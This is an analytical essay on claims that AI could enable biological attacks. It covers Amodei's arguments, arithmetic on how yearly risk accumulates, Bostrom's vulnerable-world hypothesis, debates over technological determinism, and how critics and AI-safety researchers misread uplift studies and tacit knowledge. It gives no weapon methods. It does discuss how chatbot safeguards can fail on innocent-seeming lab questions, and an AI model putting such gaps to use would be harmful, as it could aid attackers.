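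The premise that AI will replace training is the most doubtful. Amodei imagines a chatbot guiding an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, as technical support might help someone fix a computer. He means a future system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so the trial in which mid-2025 chatbots gave novices no significant advantage doesn't refute him. But he also describes the "disturbed loner" as lacking discipline. A very capable AI system could plausibly make up for missing knowledge, but it is harder to see how it would keep an impatient person working through months of failed experiments.

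Amodei gives no estimate of how many people want to kill on this scale, and writes only that there are "potentially a large number".

### The objections Amodei answers

In 2023, sceptics said chatbots added nothing to what people could find on Google. Amodei replies that Google never offered all the practical know-how, and that by the end of that year language models were "clearly" providing more than Google for some steps. RAND's comparison tested models from the summer of 2023 and found no measurable advantage in planning, so "clearly" is too strong for the public evidence.

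Sceptics then objected that chatbots couldn't help with the whole process. Amodei answers that, by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas. The laboratory trial's results are compatible with a doubling but not a tripling, though Anthropic may have measured something different.

Another objection is that society can block attacks in ways that have nothing to do with AI, such as screening DNA orders. Amodei supports mandatory screening, but points out that US federal law doesn't require it, and that in one MIT study 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of a past pandemic virus. He concedes that defences could work but complains that nobody has put them in place, so his warning is conditional on their absence.

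Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could carry out a biological attack might not want to. They might infect themselves, they couldn't easily choose their victims, and disease doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the passage at length but replaced these reasons with an ellipsis, which makes Amodei sound surer of the danger than he was. It did keep his statement that he would "bet against" attacks happening the instant they became widely possible.

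Amodei calls this reluctance "very flimsy protection". He argues that motives can change without warning and that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers are willing to prepare for a long time. The example of the hijackers answers the point about patience well, but it doesn't show that such people would choose disease. He adds that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". On the product model of risk, however, someone with the motive may still fail at a later stage, so the motive may have to appear many times before anyone succeeds.

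### How a small yearly risk adds up

Amodei reaches his conclusion by adding up the risk "across millions of people and a few years of time". The formula for adding up the years is:

chance of at least one attack in n years = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the risk in one year, given that no attack has happened before. If the risk is the same every year, the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table starts from an invented risk of 1% a year.

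| What happens to the yearly risk | Chance of an attack within 50 years | Chance within 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 1% | 39% | 95% |
| It halves every ten years | 18% | 18% |
| It halves every ten years but never falls below 0.1% | 18% | 36% |
| It doubles every ten years | 96% | Practically 100% |

If the risk of an attack is 1% a year for ten years and halves every decade after that, the yearly risks never add up to more than 20%, and the chance that an attack ever happens never passes about 18%. That chance approaches certainty only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit.

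The "sooner or later" argument therefore also assumes that defences will not improve fast enough to keep shrinking the yearly risk. Amodei gives some reasons to believe this. Diseases spread by themselves, whereas people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment. Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological content account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and he fears that companies will drop such filters to save money. He also describes political institutions as slow, comparing them in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

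These are good reasons to expect defences to lag for some years, but they don't show that the lag will be permanent. Amodei himself thinks that future technology might shift the balance towards defence. If the risk fell to 0.1% a year and stayed there, an attack would come eventually, but probably not within the first 300 years.

His own claim covers only "a few years", which is too short for a small yearly risk to add up to a large one. At 1% a year, the chance of an attack within five years is 5%. A 10% chance within five years would require about 2.1% a year. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists. With millions of lives at stake, a 5% chance would be enough to justify the precautions he wants, but because of the size of the yearly risk, not because anything possible must eventually happen.

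The same arithmetic applies to people. If each of a million people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance, it is 0.1%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and people don't act independently. One attack might inspire imitators, and a failed attempt might lead governments to tighten their defences.

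Doubt about the yearly risk also limits how confident anyone should be that an attack will happen. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of an attack within 300 years is about 95%. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% a year and a 50% chance that it is practically zero should put the chance of an attack in that period at about 48%.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), before the debate turned to chatbots. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. This is physically impossible, which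 Bostrom regards as luck.

His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition, which he thinks describes the present world, has three features:

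- **Limited policing.** States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- **Limited global governance.** States can't reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate.
- **Diverse motives.** Among the world's many people and governments are a few, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

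Bostrom writes that the existence of enough people who want mass destruction "almost follows from the law of large numbers", together with the assumption that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting it. The argument depends almost entirely on that assumption, because a large population guarantees some attackers only if the chance per person isn't too small. He supports the assumption by pointing to human diversity rather than by measuring the chance.

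If he is right, persuading or deterring potential attackers would do little to prevent an attack. Suppose an average of ten people would each carry out a successful attack. Halving that average would cut the chance of at least one successful attack only from 99.995% to 99.3%. But if the average were 0.01 people, halving it would halve the risk.

Bostrom assumes we don't know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the apocalyptic residual lowers it by 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10% of a range of three powers of ten and 5% of a range of six. This fits his estimate that halving it would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. He therefore looks to prevention, and describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He gives reasons for and against such surveillance but doesn't judge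 whether it would be worth having.

The hypothesis predicts devastation only conditionally. Bostrom writes that civilisation isn't doomed even if the hypothesis is true, because better policing and governance could prevent the disaster. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Critics may find his conditions for safety so demanding that they sound like a prediction of doom, but the outcome he describes still depends on institutions.

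The claim that dangerous capabilities will arrive is closer to determinism. Bostrom (2009) had already stated the underlying idea in *The Future of Humanity* as the "Technological Completion Conjecture". Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as research doesn't effectively cease. In Bostrom's view, funding decisions may delay a capability, but general progress will in time make it so easy to obtain that even a tiny effort succeeds.

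This is determinism about how technology develops, provided that research continues. Bostrom doesn't extend it to technology's effects, since he writes that obtaining a capability doesn't imply that anyone will use it. He also allows that the conjecture could be false, for example if some capability depended on a technology that nobody ever chose to develop.

Historical evidence can't easily settle the matter. *No True Scotland*, an essay on premodern societies whose technologies developed in surprisingly different ways, concludes that there are more viable paths than people naively assume. That is a good reason to doubt that technologies arrive in a fixed order or at a fixed date. But the conjecture has no deadline, so a society that went without an invention for a thousand years doesn't refute it. The lack of a deadline also makes the conjecture little help to anyone deciding what to do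 this decade.

### A criticism from within existential-risk research

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, have accused the field of determinism. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises what they call the field's "techno-utopian" approach, which values the future mainly for what advanced technology could make of it. Their main example is *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk in the next hundred years, but they complain that he recommends research into making very advanced AI safe instead of measures to delay, stop or democratically control it. They argue that such advice "seems to assume a kind of technological determinism", or else quietly favours building the technology.

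Cremer and Kemp add in a note that the same field is often willing to stop or delay dangerous research in biology. Someone who thought technology was unstoppable would have to think the same about virus research. Cremer and Kemp suspect that the field treats the two differently because of what researchers want, since AI is central to the techno-utopian vision and experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not. They call this determinism "prescriptive, not descriptive", which resembles Wyatt's category of determinism that people use to justify a decision. In the book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the approach also suits the interests of elites who contribute to the risk.

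It is fair to point out the inconsistency, but the accusation rests on a few publications, and there is another explanation. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that people may think bans are more feasible in biology than in AI, but had not yet seen a convincing argument for this. One possible argument is that a particular kind of virus experiment involves few laboratories and little money, while whoever leads in AI could gain profits and military power.

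Amodei similarly doubts that most kinds of international cooperation on AI will work, but sees some chance of global restraint over biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". He bases this on governments' interests rather than on an inner logic of technology. Still, he runs a company that builds AI, so he is especially open to the suspicion that he finds it convenient to believe AI is hard to stop.

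### Competition as the driving force

Calling a technology inevitable explains nothing unless someone names a cause. In a 2015 article on determinism, Allan Dafoe proposed military and economic competition as one. Societies and companies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Those that adopt the more powerful ones tend to defeat or outgrow their rivals, or the rivals copy them to keep up. A technology can therefore spread even if most people would prefer a world without it, because those who refuse it lose influence.

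Dafoe called this "military–economic adaptationism". It is the best defence of determinism about AI because it doesn't treat machines as having a will of their own and it can be tested. It predicts that people will find it hard to give up technologies that confer a large advantage and easy to give up those that don't.

Competition between countries also provides an argument that Cremer and Kemp had not found for treating experiments with dangerous viruses differently from AI. A country that abandons the experiments loses little to its rivals, but one that abandons AI may lose a great deal. So it can be consistent to call for a ban on the experiments and for safety research on AI.

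Competition supports the claim that one person will eventually attack much less strongly. Someone who releases a plague gains no customers or territory, and nobody has to copy them to keep up. Competition might explain why powerful AI gets built and why companies offer it to millions of users, but it gives no reason to expect that one of those users will want mass death, so Amodei needs separate evidence for that.

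Most states' restraint over biological weapons fits Dafoe's prediction but is a weak test of it. If Cross and Carus are right that the weapons had little military value, competition put hardly any pressure on states to keep them. The Soviet Union secretly continued its programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, yet the countries that had given theirs up don't seem to have lost much by doing so.

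Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint because they do confer an advantage. Bostrom notes that only nine states have them, partly thanks to treaties, so competition doesn't force every country to adopt a powerful technology. Yet the two superpowers and their rivals built up some 70,000 warheads, and decades of effort have brought only limited disarmament. Restraint seems to have worked better among countries that were not leading the race. That is discouraging for AI, where a few leading developers determine when new capabilities arrive.

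### Whether anyone can slow AI down

Amodei opened his January 2026 essay by calling humanity's encounter with powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Quartz interpreted his thesis as being that the prize is so valuable that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down, which is the same mechanism Dafoe describes. But in September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

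The two essays are compatible if "inevitable" refers to whether powerful AI arrives and "pace" to when. Bostrom takes this position, writing that even if people were bound to develop every possible technology, the timing and order would still matter. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Some developers say that if they don't build something, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that if their work really made no difference to when the technology arrived, it would be a waste of time and they should stop.

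The earlier arithmetic shows how much a delay could reduce the risk. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% when a dangerous capability arrives, and improving defences halve it every ten years. If the capability arrived ten years later and defences improved in the meantime, the risk would start at 0.5%, and the chance that an attack ever happens would fall from 18% to 9.5%. A delay during which nobody worked on defences would achieve much less, since the same risk would start later.

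Calls to slow down show only that the people making them believe AI's development can be steered. Companies caught in a race have good reason to want everyone to slow down together, so such calls are to be expected if Dafoe's mechanism is at work. A company or country that gave up a substantial lead without losing its influence would be much better evidence against the mechanism. Admitting independent evaluators is the only one of the three steps in Amodei's September essay that he committed Anthropic to taking without waiting for others, and a company can do that without slowing down.

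## Where critics and AI-safety researchers misread each other

Cremer and Kemp study existential risk themselves and quoted the books they criticised. Many others in the debate over AI and biology argue against a version of their opponents' view that those opponents would reject. Comparing that version with what the opponents wrote usually shows whether the objection applies to their actual view.

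### "Easier" and "will happen"

Ten years after helping to list the "myths" of synthetic biology, Filippa Lentzos co-wrote an article on AI in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024). It opened with three headlines. Vox had warned that ChatGPT "could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy", Foreign Policy had asked whether chatbots can help someone build a bioweapon, and the New York Times had run an opinion piece on how AI "may save us or construct viruses to kill us". Lentzos and colleagues described the worst case that such headlines suggest as "an increase in the use of biological weapons in the next few years".

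None of the three headlines gives a date or forecasts more attacks, and Vox's is about how hard an attack would be. The change matters because Lentzos and colleagues answer the forecast with history, arguing that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if these weapons were simple to develop. That history is good evidence that the weapons have been hard to make, but nearly all of it predates chatbots, so it can't show whether AI will make them easier to make.

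Critics have some excuse for reading the warnings as forecasts. The word "will" does appear in the two early studies that Kevin Esvelt supervised, although it refers to access to dangerous viruses, not to attacks.

### Evidence about the wrong attacker

Cross and Carus support their case against determinism with a passage by Revill and Borrie, who wrote that "programs useful for military purposes still require a sophisticated organization". Most non-state groups lack one. But the claim is limited to military usefulness, so it doesn't cover a cult or a lone attacker with no military purpose.

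Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She objects that assessments of lone actors and small groups stop at the design of an agent, which "is not a weapon" until someone has processed it, produced more of it and found a way to spread it. Her evidence is that the American and Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination problems they couldn't solve. These failures show that the later stages are hard, but they don't show that a small group would have to do everything an army does.

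AI-safety researchers sometimes make the same mistake in reverse. In a 2026 podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the host Rob Wiblin pointed out that "rogue actors" had rarely tried to make biological weapons and had hardly ever succeeded. His guest was Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Moulange first cited the Soviet programme, which he said had very likely produced viable weapons in large quantities. That example refutes the claim that biological weapons have never worked, but Wiblin had asked about people without a superpower's resources. Moulange then agreed that terrorists had been bad at making biological weapons, and argued that AI could have corrected some of their mistakes.

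### Precaution and prediction

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) places AI-enabled biological attacks "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and says that its aim is not alarmism. A critic who answers that such attacks are unlikely therefore agrees with Anthropic on that point.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley comes close to this misreading when she complains that rules for new technologies often rest on "fears and perceived vulnerabilities rather than empirical data". Missing data would be a serious flaw in a prediction, but it is less of an objection to a precaution, which people take partly because they don't have the data yet. She may understand this difference, though, and simply think that this is a bad way to make rules, which would not be a misreading.

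Critics can challenge a precaution without treating it as a forecast. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quoted Anthropic's description of its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional", then asked whether the company's tests measured what they were supposed to. Developers make it easier to confuse precautions with forecasts. In the post where it disclaims alarmism, Anthropic also wrote, without a "may" or "if", that AI models "further reduce barriers to information and know-how".

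### Who counts as a determinist

According to NTI, the title of the article by Yassif, Korol and Kane ends with "by Shaping Intentions", which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that Cross and Carus made against them.

An essay on why synthetic biology has been so hard to govern uses the label even more loosely. It divides explanations into a "technological deterministic" view, common among biosecurity practitioners, and a "social contextualist" view, common among academics. It places people in the first group because they stress dual use, the fact that the same research can do good or harm. But anyone who says the same research can do either accepts that the technology doesn't determine the outcome, which a determinist would deny.

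The essay's account is better than the labels it uses. It borrows from STS the idea of an affordance, which is what a tool enables a particular user to do. Gene-editing materials, for example, offer very little to someone without a working laboratory or the knowledge to use them. Critics and AI-safety researchers could both accept this claim that what a tool makes possible depends on the user's skills and resources.

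A critic would probably call Moulange a determinist, but he told 80,000 Hours that it is too easy to notice a capability and then assume there are "omnicidal people on every street corner". STS scholars have made this complaint for twenty years. Moulange added that low intent is not zero intent, which those scholars could also accept.

### "Tacit knowledge matters" and "nobody can get past it"

Moulange also said that AI systems' results on the Virology Capabilities Test had disproved the claim that tacit knowledge would "always and inevitably" be a barrier. The critics' published claims are weaker. Lentzos and colleagues say only that skill is "a greater barrier" than getting hold of materials. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that a group or country could build up the necessary knowledge over time, and that its speed would depend on its initial expertise and how well its working environment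 lets people learn.

Her position on individuals is much closer to the one Moulange attacks. She writes that "no single individual can possess all forms of tacit knowledge" and that all of them are necessary to repeat past work, which implies that a person working alone can't do it. Moulange also reports that biosecurity experts he meets at conferences tell him "we'll never overcome" the barrier. So some people do hold the absolute view, but it is a poor summary of what critics say about groups.

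Wiblin's summary in the same interview is fairer until the end. He called the tacit-knowledge argument probably the most reasonable response to the old fears, and explained that textbook knowledge doesn't teach people to carry out experiments or work out why they failed. But he ended by saying that people who tried "still wouldn't be able to get there", which presents a difficulty as an impossibility.

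Anthropic framed the argument similarly, writing that it would worry less if the barriers were "so great as to thwart the efforts of any novice". It then described a laboratory pilot it ran in 2024, in which eight people followed basic protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, and Anthropic suggested that tacit knowledge might be a smaller bottleneck than many people had claimed.

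The pilot is decent evidence that some novices can do some laboratory work, but it provides hardly any evidence about long or difficult projects. Anthropic acknowledged this by stressing how small and basic the experiment was. In the later and much larger trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices finished all the core tasks.

### The team that disappears from the definition

In the same post, Anthropic defined tacit knowledge as skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising subtle visual cues (the somatic kind), and parts of a protocol that nobody wrote down (the weak kind). The definition leaves out the know-how that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds in organisations and the communal kind, which she says tends to disappear when a team's members separate.

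Other people who take tacit knowledge seriously also view it too narrowly, focusing on physical skill. The introduction to Olvera's article describes it as including "muscle memory and sense memory". When Moulange explained what the virology test can't measure, he gave the examples of holding a pipette and pouring a gel.

This misreading affects which experiments look decisive. If tacit knowledge is mostly manual skill, a trial in which novices work alone at a bench tests it well, and good videos or robots might eventually replace it. If much of it belongs to teams, such a trial can show what an individual manages without a team, but it provides little evidence about how a group would build shared knowledge or whether AI would help. Hong and colleagues had their participants work alone, so neither their result nor Anthropic's pilot can refute Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on this point.

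An AI-safety researcher could reply that a small project may not need an organisation's knowledge. That would address her argument, but it would need evidence about small projects.

### Doubt and denial

Critics who question the evidence for AI-enabled biological weapons generally don't deny the danger, though they are often answered as if they did. Lentzos and colleagues wrote that the rarity of attacks is "not a reason to ignore AI". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote that she was not suggesting AI is benign. Even Cross and Carus say that a serious biological threat exists, though they expect assassinations and sabotage rather than a deliberate pandemic. Kathleen Vogel, writing for Centrum Balticum, a think tank on the Baltic region, said that AI "can be a concern for bioweapons development" but that the possibility "remains distant", a judgement about timing that safety researchers can dispute.

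A long online exchange about *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 essay, shows both the misreading and a way to resolve it. The essay examined every citation about biology in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source language models. It concluded that the citations gave "an illusion of evidence". The best of them were statements by Anthropic based on data that outsiders couldn't see, and the rest led back to one experiment without a control group.

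A co-author of the hackathon study by Gopal and colleagues, replying in a personal capacity, conceded that comparing the chatbot with a search engine would have made the study much more rigorous, and that without this comparison it didn't show that the open models of the day significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The co-author still believed that more capable open models would increase that risk. The reply asked anyone confident that chatbots wouldn't help with biological weapons whether they would also bet on chatbots having almost no effect on ordinary biology within ten years.

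The bet is a good challenge to someone who denies that AI will ever matter, but a weaker answer to someone who said that a particular set of papers had failed to prove its case. One critic took it up anyway, answering that chatbots might speed up laboratory work generally, as spreadsheets do, and that this would probably be good overall, even if terrorists' work went 40% faster along with everyone else's. By then the two sides disagreed about whether AI helps attackers more than it helps everyone else, not about whether it helps attackers at all.

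Others changed their minds in smaller ways. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* agreed that current models didn't seem very useful for bioterrorism and that the studies lacked proper controls, but thought the essay understated the case for risk. Another participant read a paper on the practical obstacles to an attack and became much less certain that chatbots ease the main ones. A further comment distinguished failing to help with the main obstacle from not helping at all, a distinction that would have shortened many of these arguments.

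### What the word "conditional" doesn't answer

The AI-safety side made its own mistake in the same exchange. Defenders of the hackathon study dismissed complaints about Llama 2 because the study's central claim was about future models. They were right about the claim, but the critic's objection was that an experiment on Llama 2 couldn't support a claim about its successors, and that a theoretical argument about future models needed its own reasons. The co-author accepted that this was "not an unreasonable criticism".

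"If A, B and C hold, AI makes an attack more likely" is not a determinist claim. A critic can accept this and still ask why the researchers studied only A. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raises this kind of objection when she complains that current assessments concentrate on the first stage of a weapon's development. Replying that the other stages are stated conditions does not answer her objection.

In Anthropic's tests of attack planning, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet. Anthropic said the tests left out know-how, access to materials and persistence. This caveat kept the claim conditional, but it did not show how often those factors would stop someone.

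### How the quarrel travels

Few people read both sides' papers, so their views depend heavily on who summarises them. Lentzos and colleagues trace one sequence of events in 2023. *Science* published a news story about the MIT classroom exercise, and a "slew of reports" followed. That autumn the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and the US government ordered an investigation of the risk. The order of events doesn't prove that the story caused the rest, and governments had other sources. Still, a very large audience had heard about a one-hour exercise with no control group before anyone published a controlled test.

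Scholars' summaries can mislead too. In a review that tries to separate hype from hazard, Lalitha Sundaram, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, warns against giving AI "near-magical qualities". She argues that its usefulness depends on the stage of the work, who is doing it and how well they can absorb new methods. Cross and Carus quote that passage against determinism, but they leave out her later worry about whether interactive training and laboratory automation might wear away the barrier of tacit knowledge.

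Sundaram errs in the other direction when she describes the RAND comparison of attack plans as a sign that AI "could erode traditional barriers of tacit knowledge". That study found no measurable benefit from chatbots and didn't test laboratory skill.

She also suggests in her review that AI might affect motive directly, by spreading stories that make biological weapons seem useful or necessary and so weaken the norm against them. Both camps have mostly missed this idea. Technology would be changing intent, but through persuasion and politics, and this could happen even if chatbots never taught anyone any biology.

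Sometimes the two sides have not seen each other's evidence. Moulange complains that experts in security studies tell him about tacit knowledge without having heard of the Virology Capabilities Test. Cross and Carus wrote in a footnote that no public information showed whether anyone had tried out AI's advice "in any practical setting". Anthropic had published its small laboratory pilot about six weeks before their article appeared, but after they had submitted it.

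### How much weight to give worst cases

Critics and AI-safety researchers would still disagree if they read each other correctly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to starting from worst cases because it hides the trouble real users have following AI's instructions. Cross and Carus think talk of catastrophe diverts limited resources from more likely attacks. Anthropic starts from worst cases because a contagious disease could spread far beyond its first victims.

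Suppose a pandemic attack has a 0.1% chance of happening in some period and would kill 10 million people, while a small attack has a 20% chance and would kill 100. The expected death toll is 10,000 for the pandemic and 20 for the small attack. The pandemic matters more unless its true probability is below 0.0002%, which is 500 times lower than assumed. These figures are invented, but they show why a critic can't just say that the worst case is very unlikely. The critic has to argue that it is unlikely enough to offset its much higher death toll, or that money spent on it would achieve nothing.

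Critics could make more use of that second argument. The two sides may also agree about the near future. One reader of a dispute between Lentzos and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, suggested that both thought a catastrophe was extremely unlikely soon, and that the funder simply cared more about later decades and rare disasters.

### Who has to prove what

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants any regulation to be based on observation of scientists using AI in their work. Anthropic added safeguards when it could no longer rule out that a model would help a novice. Each standard requires the other side to produce evidence that may not exist. Moulange points out that the most direct evidence would be an attack, which nobody wants. Some of the other evidence is secret. He cites testimony to the US Senate that classified records show a desire to use biological weapons strategically,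 but the public can't check this claim, just as *Propaganda or Science* could not check Anthropic's data.

Sceptics also have to support their own claims. David Thorstad's *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) discusses Toby Ord's warning that, as biology becomes more accessible, there is "more chance that you get one of these people" who want a worldwide catastrophe. Earlier in the series, Thorstad had written that experts widely consider the existential risk from biology this century to be quite low. A reader objected that he had cited only three groups, two of them connected with the same researcher, and that anyone who claims a consensus has to show it. The reader was right about that, but the lack of a proven consensus does not support Ord's view.

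More testing may not solve the problem for either side. According to the essay with the two camps, tests of AI models, uplift studies and forecasts will probably never settle who can do what, because the answer depends on so many local circumstances. If so, policy will often depend on which side has to prove its case. It seems reasonable to require more evidence for measures that are harder to reverse or that give up more benefits. A filter that a company can loosen next month needs less evidence than a ban on open models, which would also take away whatever good they do.

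### Which barriers policy should protect

Lentzos and colleagues consider skill a bigger barrier than materials. Anthropic thinks that cheaper DNA and standard laboratory kits have already weakened the material barriers, and that AI is now weakening the knowledge barrier too. Both could be right, and governments need to work out which barriers they can strengthen.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes making it harder for weapons programmes to learn. Export controls force a secret programme to buy equipment from scattered suppliers, and the parts may not work together, so its scientists have to run more experiments and find more gaps in their knowledge. The threat of an inspection can make a programme halt work, move equipment or destroy some of its stocks, as she says happened in the programmes of Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo. She advises against making regulation the first response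 to a new technology.

The 2023 exchange brought out a weakness in chatbot safeguards. The hackathon study's co-author recalled being new to a laboratory, when most of the questions worth asking a senior student were about which method to use to check an experiment. A chatbot could now answer them. The critic replied that such questions are innocent in themselves, so a company can't block them without also blocking ordinary biologists, and that rules for open models alone wouldn't stop closed ones from answering.

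The two sides agree more about defences outside AI. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, told Transformer that "the vast majority of things" that would reduce biological risk have nothing to do with AI, and Steph Batalis agreed. Anthropic also supports stronger screening of DNA orders. But a government that can make its own DNA could largely bypass screening, and export controls do little to stop a person who can buy everything at home. The barrier a government should strengthen first therefore depends on whether it is more worried about attacks by other governments or by individuals.
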